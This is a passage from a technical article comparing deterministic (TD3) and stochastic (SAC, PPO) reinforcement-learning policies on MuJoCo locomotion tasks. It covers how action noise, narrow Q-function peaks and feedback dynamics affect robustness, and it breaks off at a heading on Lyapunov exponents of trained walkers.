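# Deterministic policies in continuous control and their robustness to action noise and adversarial inputs

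## TD3, SAC and the perturbations a controller meets

Continuous control is reinforcement learning with actions that vary continuously, such as the torque at a robot's knee or the angle of a rudder. An agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. Several widely used algorithms produce a deterministic policy, μ(s), which returns one action for each state s. Others produce a stochastic policy, π(a|s), which gives a probability distribution over actions a, from which the agent draws one.

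A deterministic controller can do very well in simulation and then fail when a small error enters its motor commands or sensor readings. The weakness may be determinism itself, or the controller may never have been trained under such disturbances, in which case the remedy is to change the training and the policy can stay deterministic. The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and SAC, which learns a stochastic one, share most of their machinery.

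### A simulated walker and three relatives

Most experiments on the question use simulated robots running in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and the Walker2d task is typical. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, part of the documentation for the Gymnasium library of test tasks, describes a two-legged figure of seven body parts that moves in a vertical plane. Every 0.008 seconds the controller receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and the velocities of the body and its joints. It answers with an action vector of six torques, each between −1 and 1. The reward for one step is

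reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

Driving all six joints at full torque subtracts only 0.006 points from the reward at each step, while staying upright adds one point, so a controller gains little by using less torque. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends early if the torso leaves the range of 0.8 to 2.0 metres in height or tilts by a radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. The starting posture varies by no more than 0.005 in any coordinate, and the simulator adds no randomness afterwards, so any variation between two standard test runs of a deterministic policy comes from those small initial differences.

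Three other tasks recur in the literature, and the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant* pages give their current specifications.

| Task | Body | Torques | Observations | Main condition that ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, in a plane | 3 | 11 | Height of 0.7 m or less, or a tilt of 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | Two legs, in a plane | 6 | 17 | Height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or a tilt of 1 radian |
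| HalfCheetah | Front and back leg, in a plane | 6 | 17 | None |
| Ant | Four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 105 | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |

Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah episodes always run to the step limit. Ant's termination rule does not check which way up the robot is, so tipping over need not end the episode, and Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, group Ant with HalfCheetah among the environments of "stable length". These rules affect scores because a Hopper that falls at step 200 loses the reward from the remaining 800 steps, however well it was moving, whereas a HalfCheetah that stumbles at that point still has those steps in which to recover.

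### Returns, Q-functions and the optimal policy

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s,a), and a transition density p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone. The return from step t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards,

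R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. Since 100 steps of Walker2d take 0.8 seconds, a fall four seconds away barely registers in the value of the present action. Published scores are usually undiscounted totals over a whole episode; without any added perturbation, that total is the nominal return.

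The Q-function Q(s,a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = E[r + γ Q(s′,a′)], where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Every algorithm below that learns a Q-function adjusts its estimate of the left side of this equation to bring it closer to the right side.

A classical result is that a fully observed MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Let Q⋆(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. A stochastic policy's expected return from s is at most the average of Q⋆(s,a) over the actions it might draw, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Always taking the best action is therefore at least as good as randomizing. When actions are continuous, a best action must also exist, which is guaranteed if Q⋆ is continuous in a over a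 closed box such as [−1,1]⁶.

This result applies to a single MDP with fixed p and r. If random noise from a fixed distribution corrupts every torque, one can fold the noise into p, and the noisy walker becomes a new MDP with its own optimal deterministic policy, perhaps one with a more cautious gait. A deterministic policy can therefore still be the best possible answer to random action noise, but the result does not guarantee that the policy that is optimal without noise will perform well with it. The result also no longer applies as it stands once the agent sees only a corrupted version of the state, or once an adversary adapts to the policy.

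### The deterministic policy gradient and TD3

With continuous actions a program cannot list the options and pick the best. Actor-critic methods train two networks instead: an actor μθ(s), with weights θ, that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates Q(s,a). The deterministic policy gradient says how to change the actor:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μθ(s) · ∇a Q(s,a) at a = μθ(s) ]

The factor ∇a Q gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate of the return. The factor ∇θ μθ(s) converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights, and the expectation averages over states. The formula evaluates the critic's gradient only at the exact action the actor chose, so it does not account for how steeply the value drops at nearby actions.

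Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) applied this formula with deep networks. Fujimoto and colleagues then proposed an improved version, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). New methods still build on TD3, including those in the 2025 thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. One iteration of TD3 with the original settings goes as follows.

1. The actor computes μθ(s). The program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each torque, advances the simulator by one step, and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of the agent's whole experience.
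2. The program draws 100 stored transitions at random. For each, a slow-moving copy of the actor, known as the target actor, supplies an action for s′, and the program adds noise of standard deviation 0.2, clipped to ±0.5. This is target policy smoothing, which discourages sharp peaks in the critic.
3. Slow-moving copies of two critics evaluate that action, and the lower estimate enters the learning target, y = r + γ min(Q₁′, Q₂′). After a fall there is no future to value, and y is simply r.
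4. Both critics take a gradient step that brings their estimates of Q(s,a) closer to y.
5. On every second iteration the actor takes a step along the deterministic policy gradient of the first critic, and the slow copies move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

DDPG uses a single critic, leaves out the noise in step 2 and updates the actor with every critic update. TD3 adds the second critic because an actor trained to maximise an imperfect critic's estimates tends to choose actions that the critic overvalues, and the error then feeds into the next target. In Fujimoto and colleagues' ablation on Walker2d, average return fell from 4,565 to 2,579 when they removed the rule of taking the lower of the two critics' estimates.

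In the TD3 experiments, each agent trained for one million steps and, every 5,000 steps, was tested over ten episodes without exploration noise. The published scores therefore measure performance without the noise that was added to the agent's torques during training.

### SAC and PPO

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, keeps the replay buffer and the paired critics but trains a stochastic policy, and for a different objective:

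J(π) = Σ E[ r(s,a) + λ H(π(·|s)) ]

Here H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its actions are, and λ is the entropy coefficient, which the SAC papers write as α and call the temperature. The actor outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each torque, and implementations usually squeeze the sampled number into [−1,1] with a tanh function. An iteration of the version now in common use has these steps:

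1. The agent draws an action from π(·|s), applies it, and stores the transition. The policy's own spread does the exploring.
2. For each transition in a random batch, the program draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy at s′ and forms the target y = r + γ [min(Q₁′, Q₂′) − λ log π(a′|s′)]. The critics move towards it.
3. The actor expresses its action as a smooth function of the state and a random number, so that gradients can pass through the draw, and takes a step that raises Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s).
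4. The program adjusts λ.

In the first version of SAC, the user set λ by scaling the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) made entropy a constraint, so that the user sets a minimum entropy and λ becomes the multiplier that enforces it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding loss as E[−λ (log π(a|s) + H̄)], where H̄ is the target entropy. Minimizing this loss raises λ when the policy's entropy is below H̄ and lowers λ when it is above. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues point out in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the target stays constant throughout training, so the agent must keep the same average randomness even after it has found an optimum that would be deterministic.

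In *OffCon³*, Ball and Roberts (2021) show algebraically that SAC differs from DDPG only in having a stochastic actor and an objective that rewards entropy; without these, its updates reduce to DDPG's. The entropy term is mainly what keeps the policy random. When they trained a stochastic actor without it on HalfCheetah, the policy's variance quickly shrank towards zero, as the classical result suggests it would in a deterministic simulator. They also compared TD3 with SAC under matched network sizes, learning rates and other settings, with five random seeds each. Nominal returns showed no statistically significant difference on Walker2d, Ant and a humanoid task, while SAC did better on HalfCheetah and TD3 on Hopper. With only five seeds, the tests could have missed a real difference. Even so, if one algorithm turned out to be far more robust than the other, better nominal performance would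 be an unlikely explanation.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns on-policy, from data its current policy has just produced. It runs its stochastic policy for a batch of steps and estimates how much better each action turned out than a value network had predicted. It then makes the better actions more probable, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round. Haarnoja and colleagues describe PPO as needing new samples for each gradient step. This slightly overstates the problem, since PPO normally makes several passes over a batch, but it then discards data that TD3 and SAC would keep. PPO learns from the outcomes of the actions it sampled, rather than by following a critic's slope with respect to the action. Because the sampling is random, a gait that works only when every torque is exact will earn low returns during training.

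### What runs at test time

Much of this randomness disappears before anyone measures performance. In their experiments Haarnoja and colleagues scored SAC by the mean of its action distribution, and they switched off the exploration noise of PPO and DDPG as well. On Ant, taking the mean generally gave a higher return than sampling did, and they advise making the final policy deterministic for best performance. This practice is mean-action evaluation. (With a tanh at the output, "mean" is loose: implementations usually pass the mean of the underlying Gaussian through the tanh, which yields the median torque.)

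A SAC policy may be stochastic only during training. A SAC walker evaluated with its mean action maps each state to a single action, as a TD3 walker does. If one of them withstands a push that topples the other, the difference must come from what training did to the two networks, not from determinism at run time. To test the effect of run-time determinism directly, an experimenter could run one trained SAC network twice under the same disturbance, once with sampled actions and once with the mean.

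### Where a disturbance can enter

A disturbance can enter through the action, the observation, the dynamics or the policy's parameters. In each case it may be random, or an adversary may choose it to lower the return, usually within a fixed perturbation budget.

| Place | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance | How training can include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: the body executes μ(s) + δ | Motor noise | An opponent alters or replaces torques | Exploration noise, sampled actions, or an opponent that learns alongside the agent |
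| Observation: the policy computes μ(s + δ) while the body remains in s | Sensor noise | The worst false reading within a bound ε | Noisy or deliberately misleading observations |
| Dynamics: p itself changes | Unknown mass or friction, gusts | The worst parameters or pushes from a permitted set | New physical parameters in each episode, or an opponent that pushes |
| Parameters: θ becomes θ + δ | Rounding of stored weights | The most damaging small change of weights | Random changes to the weights during exploration |

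The effect of random noise depends on its correlation over time and on clipping, as well as on its size. Gaussian noise is independent from step to step, whereas Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which the original DDPG used for exploration, drifts. With the settings that Hollenstein and colleagues took from a popular implementation, each value keeps 99.85% of the one before it, so a torque can be biased in one direction for hundreds of steps. On Mountain-Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, they found that purely random driving scored about the same with either noise, but training solved the task only with the drifting noise. The simulator also clips torques at a limit, so when a policy already commands the maximum of +1, noise can only reduce the torque.

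A simulator update can change the dynamics even when nobody is testing robustness. According to the Farama Foundation, versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d gave the left foot a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and version 5 sets both to 1.9. A controller trained in version 4 therefore has higher friction on its right foot in version 5. This difference persists at every step, unlike random errors, which may cancel out.

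A disturbance may be only partly included in training. TD3's replay buffer contains transitions with noisy torques, so training includes the outcomes of slightly wrong actions. But its actor update evaluates the exact action μθ(s), and the only noise that enters the value of later actions is the artificial noise in the critic's target. SAC and PPO instead optimize the return of the stochastic policies they execute. For adversarial disturbances, timing also matters. During training, the policy can adapt as its adversary changes, whereas an attacker at test time can search a fixed network for weaknesses.

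## How training can choose an action that noise ruins

Training moves the TD3 actor towards the action with the highest critic value. A robot with noisy motors executes a slightly different action, and how much return it loses depends on the shape of the Q-function around the chosen action. The deterministic policy gradient uses only the Q-function's slope at the chosen action, so training can leave the policy on a high, very narrow peak.

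### Noise costs most where Q bends sharply

Suppose the policy chooses μ = μ(s) and the body executes μ + ξ. The error ξ has mean zero, and its components are independent, each with standard deviation σ. If Q is smooth in the action, a Taylor expansion gives

Q(s, μ + ξ) ≈ Q(s, μ) + ξᵀ∇aQ + ½ ξᵀ(∇²aQ)ξ

Here ∇²aQ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the torques. On average the middle term vanishes, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the last term the products of different components also average to zero, while each squared component averages σ². This leaves

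E[Q(s, μ + ξ)] ≈ Q(s, μ) + ½σ² tr ∇²aQ(s, μ)

where tr, the trace, adds up the curvatures along the separate torques.

At a peak inside the torque limits, the return does not curve upward in any direction, so small noise can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If the curvature is −20 along each of a walker's six torques, noise of σ = 0.1 in one action lowers the return by ½ × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 points on average. Doubling the noise makes the loss four times as large.

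A noise-free objective contains only Q(s, μ), so a narrow peak and a broad one of equal height score the same. Once the actor reaches the top of either, ∇aQ is zero and the updates stop.

Ball and Roberts use the same expansion to compare a deterministic objective with a stochastic one. J_D averages Q(s, μ(s)) over states, while J_R also averages over Gaussian actions with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. For a single torque,

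J_R ≈ J_D + ½σ² E[∂²Q/∂a² at a = μ(s)]

For a policy that sits at the peak of Q, J_R is therefore the lower of the two. (One sentence of their text reverses the order, but the formula and their conclusion agree.) They argue that training with a fixed σ favours a critic that is smoother in the action, since a smoother critic has a smaller penalty. That is true of the critic as an estimate, but the true Q-function depends on the task and the policy, and smoothing the estimate does not reduce the return lost in a real stumble. To lose less, the policy has to move to actions, or adopt a gait, around which the true return falls off gradually.

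Both calculations disturb a single action and hold Q fixed, but the losses add up over an episode. If Q is the Q-function of the exact controller, the noisy controller's discounted return minus the exact controller's equals the sum over steps of γᵗ E[Q(s, μ + ξ) − Q(s, μ)], with states taken from the noisy controller's path. At γ = 0.99, the weights γᵗ in a long episode sum to nearly 100, so an average loss of 0.6 per action lowers the discounted return by about 60.

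The second-order formula is accurate only for small σ. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, derive a relation that holds at any noise level. They define a smoothed Q-function, Q̃(s,a), as the average of Q over Gaussian noise centred on a, and prove that for a single torque

∂Q̃/∂(σ²) = ½ ∂²Q̃/∂a²

A small increase in the variance of the action noise changes the expected value by that increase times half the curvature of the value function, as already smoothed by the existing noise. At a peak the curvature is negative, so less variance means more return, and a stochastic policy that can adjust its own variance tends to reduce it. In a one-dimensional test by Nachum and colleagues, their Smoothie algorithm shrank its variance almost to zero as it neared the best action, but training cannot remove the noise of a real motor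 in this way.

The curvature of Q at the chosen action can also be a poor predictor of the loss from noise. Suppose the policy commands the maximum torque of +1, where noise can only reduce the torque, and Q is still rising there with slope g. The average executed torque is then about 1 − 0.4σ, so the loss is about 0.4gσ, which is proportional to σ rather than σ². Or suppose Q is flat around the chosen action, so the local curvature is zero, but drops steeply 0.1 away on one side, as it might where a foot no longer clears the ground. Noise of σ = 0.1 crosses that edge about one time in six, while noise of σ = 0.02 almost never does.

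### A narrow peak and a broad one

For example, suppose a controller outputs a single torque, and in some state Q consists of two Gaussian bumps. One is centred at −0.5, with height 1.0 and width (standard deviation) 0.05. The other is centred at 0.5, with height 0.8 and width 0.3. Without noise, the best action is −0.5, where the narrow bump peaks.

Averaging a Gaussian bump of width w over Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian bump, with the same area and the larger width √(w² + σ²). Its height is therefore the old height multiplied by w/√(w² + σ²). Leaving aside the clipping of torques, the expected values at the two centres are:

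| Noise σ | Aim at the narrow bump | Aim at the broad bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The ranking reverses at σ ≈ 0.038, which is less than half the noise that TD3 adds to its torques while collecting data.

The curvature formula predicts the correct direction of the change but overestimates its size for the narrow bump at σ = 0.1. The curvature at the top of this bump is −1.0/0.05² = −400, so the formula predicts a value of 1 − 2 = −1, while the true value is 0.45. For the broad bump, it predicts 0.756, close to the true value of 0.759. The approximation is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the width of the peak.

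The penalty grows with the number of torques. If the bumps have the same widths along each of six torques, the reduction factors multiply, so noise of 0.1 on every joint cuts the narrow peak to 0.008 and the broad one to 0.58. The broad peak is now higher once σ exceeds about 0.014.

Noise-free training does not always end on the narrow peak, because gradient ascent climbs whichever slope it starts on. In the one-torque example, it reaches the narrow peak from about a third of the starting points between −1 and 1, and the broad peak from the rest. Nachum and colleagues showed this dependence with a reward made of two Gaussian bumps. They started the policy on the worse bump, and DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, stayed there. Its exploration noise was wide enough for the critic to learn about the better bump, but the actor used the critic's slope only at its current action. Smoothie, which follows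 the slope of Q̃, moved to the better bump.

A deterministic actor may therefore end on a broad peak by luck. The noise-free objective does not favor that peak, and a method that searches harder for the maximum of Q may be more likely to find the narrow one.

### Known noise leaves a deterministic policy optimal

The remedy in the two-bump example is to aim at 0.5, which is still a single exact action. Two definitions make the earlier idea of folding noise into the dynamics exact. For noise of known distribution that is independent from step to step, and a commanded action a, let

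r̃(s,a) = E[r(s, a + ξ)] and p̃(s′|s,a) = E[p(s′|s, a + ξ)]

where both expectations run over ξ. These define an ordinary MDP whose action is the command, and the classical result again guarantees a deterministic optimal policy, provided a best command exists. The new Q-function contains the averaging, so a peak that noise would flatten is already flat in it. Nachum and colleagues give the corresponding Bellman equation for a policy with Gaussian noise, with the average over the current action inside the equation.

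When the noise drifts over time, the current error helps predict the next one, so the state must include the current value of the noise. If the controller cannot observe that value, the problem becomes a partially observed MDP, and a policy with memory may do better than one without.

The return without noise and the return with noise are thus separate objectives. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) studies the common practice of training with random actions, in this case μ(s) plus independent noise, and then removing the noise for deployment. In this setting, noise biases the training objective. Reducing the noise brings the objective closer to the return of the deployed policy, but learning can slow down or stop at a poor local optimum. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov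 Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same construction for tasks that also have cost functions. For a robot with noisy motors, the bias is reversed, because the robot will earn the return with noise and noise-free training optimizes the wrong objective.

Montenegro and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the transition density changes at a limited rate as the action changes. Simulators with deterministic transitions, such as the standard MuJoCo walkers, have no such density, so guarantees that rest on this assumption do not directly apply to them.

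### The same controller under additive and multiplicative noise

Whether noise changes the best policy at all depends on the kind of noise, and a linear system with one variable is enough to show it. Let

x′ = 1.2x + u, with a cost of x² at each step

where x is a deviation from some target and u is the control. Without control the deviation grows by 20% a step. A policy u = −kx, with gain k, gives x′ = (1.2 − k)x, so k = 1.2 removes the deviation in a single step. The total cost from a starting point x is then just x², or 1.00 per unit of x².

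The first case adds an independent random error of standard deviation σ to u. The expected cost of the next state becomes (1.2 − k)²x² + σ². The extra σ² is the same for every k, so the best gain stays at 1.2 however strong the noise is. This fits the curvature formula because the cost is quadratic in u, so its curvature is constant and noise adds the same amount whatever the action.

Multiplicative noise behaves differently. Suppose the motor delivers u(1 + ν), where ν has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so that larger commands carry larger errors. Then

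E[x′²] = [(1.2 − k)² + 0.25k²] x²

The bracket is smallest at k = 1.2/1.25 = 0.96. If m is the bracket's value, the total expected cost per unit of x² is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

| Gain | Cost without noise | Cost with multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, best without noise | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.96, best with noise | 1.06 | 1.40 |

Both gains define deterministic policies. The lower gain costs 6% more in a noise-free test and about 10% less under the noise.

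The example is a special case of a problem that *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019) studies for systems of any size. The paper shows that the optimal policy is linear feedback, which is deterministic, and that the controller does not need to observe the noise. In the formula for the gain, a term that grows with the noise variance is added to the penalty on control effort. Multiplicative noise therefore penalizes large commands even when, as in the scalar example, the objective has no penalty on control effort.

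At higher noise levels, whether the expected cost is finite depends on the gain. If ν has standard deviation 1, the gain of 1.2 gives m = 1.44 and the expected cost grows without limit. The best gain is now 0.6, which gives m = 0.72 and an expected cost of 3.57. Gravell and colleagues warn that a learning method that ignores uncertainty may converge to a fragile policy or fail to converge. This system is about the simplest in which the fragile policy is perfect without noise.

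A gain tuned for random errors can be less robust to some constant ones. If the motor's strength is wrong by a constant factor, the gain of 1.2 keeps the system stable when the motor delivers between 17% and 183% of the command, and the gain of 0.96 does so between 21% and 229%. The lower gain tolerates a stronger motor but fails slightly sooner as the motor weakens.

### How the actor exploits errors in the critic

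So far Q has been the true Q-function. TD3 has to learn an estimate of it, and trains the actor to choose actions with high estimated values, even where those values peak only because of estimation errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this produces overestimation under mild conditions. Their proof compares a small actor update along the critic's gradient with a hypothetical update of the same size along the gradient of the true value. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the actual updated policy as for the hypothetical one, because the actual update follows the critic's gradient. The true value is at least as high for the hypothetical policy. If the critic does not underestimate the hypothetical policy, it must therefore overestimate the actual one. They also measured the effect in DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with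 the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The estimates were clearly too high.

A critic can also have nearly correct values and badly wrong slopes. Suppose its error is a ripple with an amplitude of only 0.01 that repeats every 0.05 units of torque. The ripple's slope reaches 1.26, which is comparable to the broad bump's maximum of 1.62 above. Training penalizes errors in the values but, as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) notes, doesn't explicitly constrain the gradient that the actor follows. Curvature is even more sensitive to such errors, and the same ripple's second derivative reaches 158. A learned critic's curvature is therefore weak evidence of how badly noise would hurt the real controller.

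The shape of the learned critic also depends on the task. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) plots critics for tasks with a single action dimension. In the ordinary inverted pendulum task, where a cart balances a pole, the critic's value varies smoothly with the action. In versions that restrict the actions, the critic has many local optima, and a single actor often settles on a lower one than extra actors find. The paper's method is designed to find higher peaks, which are not necessarily broader.

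An action on a false peak performs poorly even when the motors execute it exactly, so a noise-free test can expose it, and new data near that action will tend to correct the critic. An action on a true narrow peak performs as well as the critic predicts until noise is added. More noise-free data will only confirm its value, and a higher nominal return does not show that the policy has avoided such a peak.

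### What TD3's two sources of noise protect against

Fujimoto and colleagues designed target policy smoothing because deterministic policies "can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate". Because of the noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the next action, the learning target contains, averaged over many updates, the value of a neighbourhood of actions. (The clipping at ±0.5 affects only about one draw in 80.)

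Smoothing limits the spread of errors from one state to the states before it. If a false peak of height 1.0 and width 0.05 is exactly at the next action, the whole error would enter the target without smoothing, but noise of 0.2 reduces the average error to about 0.24.

In the TD3 paper's ablation, removing smoothing lowered the average return from 3,305 to 2,393 on Hopper and from 4,565 to 4,034 on Walker2d. The return fell by about 6% on HalfCheetah and by under 1% on Ant. Adding only smoothing to the paper's tuned version of DDPG raised the return on three of the four tasks and lowered it on Hopper. These results show that smoothing helps training, but they do not measure robustness because all the tests ran without noise.

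The noise affects the next action only. The stored reward and next state come from the action a that the simulator actually executed, so the critic learns the return from executing a exactly now and noisy actions afterwards. In the notation of Nachum and colleagues,

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ Q̃(s′, μ(s′))]

with the smoothed function on the right and the ordinary one on the left. The actor then maximizes the ordinary one.

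The scalar controller shows how much this can matter. Apply the multiplicative noise to every later action, keep the gain of 1.2 for those actions, and execute the current action exactly. The future cost per unit of x′² rises from 1.00 to 1.56, so the estimated cost of the current action is

x² + 1.56(1.2x + u)²

Its minimum is still at u = −1.2x, so the policy is unchanged even though the value estimate now accounts for the noise. The best gain changes only if the current action is noisy too, which adds the term 0.25u² to (1.2x + u)² and lowers the gain from 1.2 to 0.96.

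In a task with more than one state variable, smoothing can influence behaviour by changing how highly the critic values different states. Suppose one route leads to a state that offers only the narrow bump and another leads to a state that offers only the broad one. With target noise of 0.2, the critic values these states at about 0.24 and 0.67, and the policy learns to take the route to the broad bump. But if a single state offers both bumps, the actor still chooses the narrow one, because its update adds no noise to the action. The target value for that state is then about 0.24, although a policy that chose the broad bump would earn about 0.67 under the same noise.

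Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that smoothing might make policies safer in random environments because it resembles SARSA, an older algorithm. SARSA learns the value of the policy it actually runs, including exploration, and so tends to favour actions that withstand perturbation. Smoothing resembles SARSA in how it treats later actions, but not the current one, and their experiments did not test the suggestion.

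TD3's exploration noise, with standard deviation 0.1, gives the critic examples of nearby actions, which helps correct false peaks close to the policy. It also takes the walker into states that small torque errors produce, so the actor gets some practice at recovering from them. However, the noise does not lower the value of a sharp action, because the program stores the executed torque in the replay buffer and the critic attributes the outcome to that torque. If the simulator added the same noise and the program stored the command instead, the objective would change, and the critic would learn the command's value averaged over the noise, as in the noisy MDP above.

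TD3 and SAC explore with similar amounts of noise on average, though SAC can distribute its randomness unevenly over states. Ball and Roberts calculate that Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, as used in TD3, has an entropy of about −0.88 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of entropy) per torque. The SAC target in their experiments is −1 nat per torque, roughly equivalent to Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.09. However, SAC's actor update averages the critic over the policy's randomness, and TD3's does not. If SAC turns out to tolerate action noise better, this difference in the objective is a more natural explanation than the amount of noise in the data.

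### Landscapes with and without randomness

If averaging over actions flattens narrow peaks, it should also change how the training objective varies with the policy's weights. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 looked for this change by plotting or probing an objective as a function of those weights. Later work also applied this technique to the measured return.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, began with a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They computed the exact gradient, so there was no sampling error, but training still led to the poorer reward from about a quarter of random starting points. When they added an entropy bonus and let it decay during training, no starting point led there. The bonus changed the shape of the objective, and therefore where gradient ascent could get stuck.

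They then trained policies on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each policy computed its mean action as a linear function of the state and added Gaussian noise with a fixed σ that they chose. They scored every policy without noise (σ = 0). On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with σ above 0.1 finished with average returns two to eight times higher than those trained at σ = 0.1, and the best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times that at σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, all noise levels led to similar final returns.

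To measure curvature, they moved the weights a small distance forwards and backwards in many random directions and recorded the change in return. Around one poor Hopper solution, the return without noise curved detectably downwards in about 85% of directions, as it would around a local peak. With σ = 1, nearly all the curvatures were within sampling error of zero. The objective with noise rose steadily along a straight line from that solution to a good one. They found similar rising paths between some, but not all, of the other pairs of solutions they tried on Hopper and Walker2d, and none on HalfCheetah.

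These results agree with the two-bump calculation that randomness can remove peaks that trap a noise-free search. However, they concern how easily training finds a good policy, and the final scores come from noise-free tests, so they don't show whether a policy with a higher return at σ = 0 keeps it when the motors are noisy. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) makes a similar, equally tentative suggestion that the randomness of reinforcement learning could explain why it often avoids poor local minima.

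Bekci and Gümüs (2020), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Actor Critic Methods*, produced the more striking pictures. They trained SAC and TD3 on Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, and then plotted the loss that each actor minimizes around its trained weights θ\*:

f(x, y) = J(θ\* + xω₁ + yω₂)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are random directions and x and y run from −1 to 1. For SAC with its entropy term, the surface descended to a clear minimum on all four tasks. With the entropy coefficient set to zero it became irregular, most of all on Hopper. For TD3 the pictures with and without target smoothing looked much alike, and so did the average returns.

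Comparing SAC with and without entropy gives suggestive evidence about the effect of averaging over actions, but the plots do not isolate that effect. Without entropy, the actor is not strictly deterministic because it can still output a spread of actions, although Ball and Roberts's HalfCheetah result suggests that this spread soon shrinks. Setting the entropy coefficient to zero also changes the critic's targets, the data and the final weights. Since the critic supplies most of the actor's loss, a jagged surface may reflect a jagged critic rather than a jagged true return.

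A two-dimensional plot shows only one plane through the space of an actor's weights, which number about 129,000 on Walker2d with the layer sizes that Fujimoto and colleagues report. Bekci and Gümüs acknowledge that an irregular plot proves the full surface is irregular somewhere, but a smooth plot only suggests that it is smooth. They also conclude that comparing the smoothness of two algorithms does not indicate which performs better. Ahmed and colleagues add that two solutions that look isolated along a line may be connected by a route outside it, and that random directions can miss the few that an optimizer would follow.

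The axes are the larger obstacle to using the plot to study motor noise. A step along ω₁ changes the policy in every state, by a different amount in each, whereas motor noise leaves the policy unchanged and alters each action independently. A plot of measured return against torque errors would address motor noise directly.

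## How a small disturbance becomes a fall

A torque error lasts one step, but it leaves the body in a slightly different state. The policy responds to that state with a different action, which changes the next state too. The Q-function includes these later effects, which is one reason it can curve sharply around an action. The size of the effects depends on whether the loop formed by policy and body shrinks small differences or enlarges them.

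### Contraction, expansion and the Lyapunov exponent

Let f(s,a) be the next state in a deterministic simulator. Compare two identical walkers, one of which executes μ(s) + ξ at the first step while the other executes μ(s). Their next states differ by about d₁ = Bξ, where B is the rate at which the next state changes with the action. The policy then receives two different states, so its actions differ by Kd₁, where K is the slope of the policy with respect to the state. The body would also carry part of the difference forward under equal torques, by an amount Ad₁. Together,

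d₂ ≈ (A + BK) d₁

and the same rule gives each later difference, with A, B and K evaluated at the current state.

The control loop contracts when repeated steps shrink a deviation and expands when they enlarge it. The scalar system x′ = 1.2x + u expands without control, but with a gain of 0.96 (u = −0.96x), each step multiplies a deviation by 0.24, so an error of 0.01 falls below 0.001 in two steps. A walker has many state variables, so an error can shrink in some directions while growing in others.

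The maximal Lyapunov exponent Λ measures the average rate in the direction of fastest growth:

Λ = lim (1/t) ln(‖d_t‖ / ‖d₀‖) as t → ∞, for a vanishingly small d₀

A small error grows roughly as exp(Λt). At Λ = 0.05 per step, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 after ln(1000)/0.05 ≈ 138 steps, or 1.1 seconds of Walker2d time. An error ten times smaller takes only 46 steps longer, so more precise motors delay the divergence but don't prevent it. The formula applies only while the error is small, because two walkers in different phases of their stride cannot keep moving apart exponentially.

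### Exponents of trained walkers

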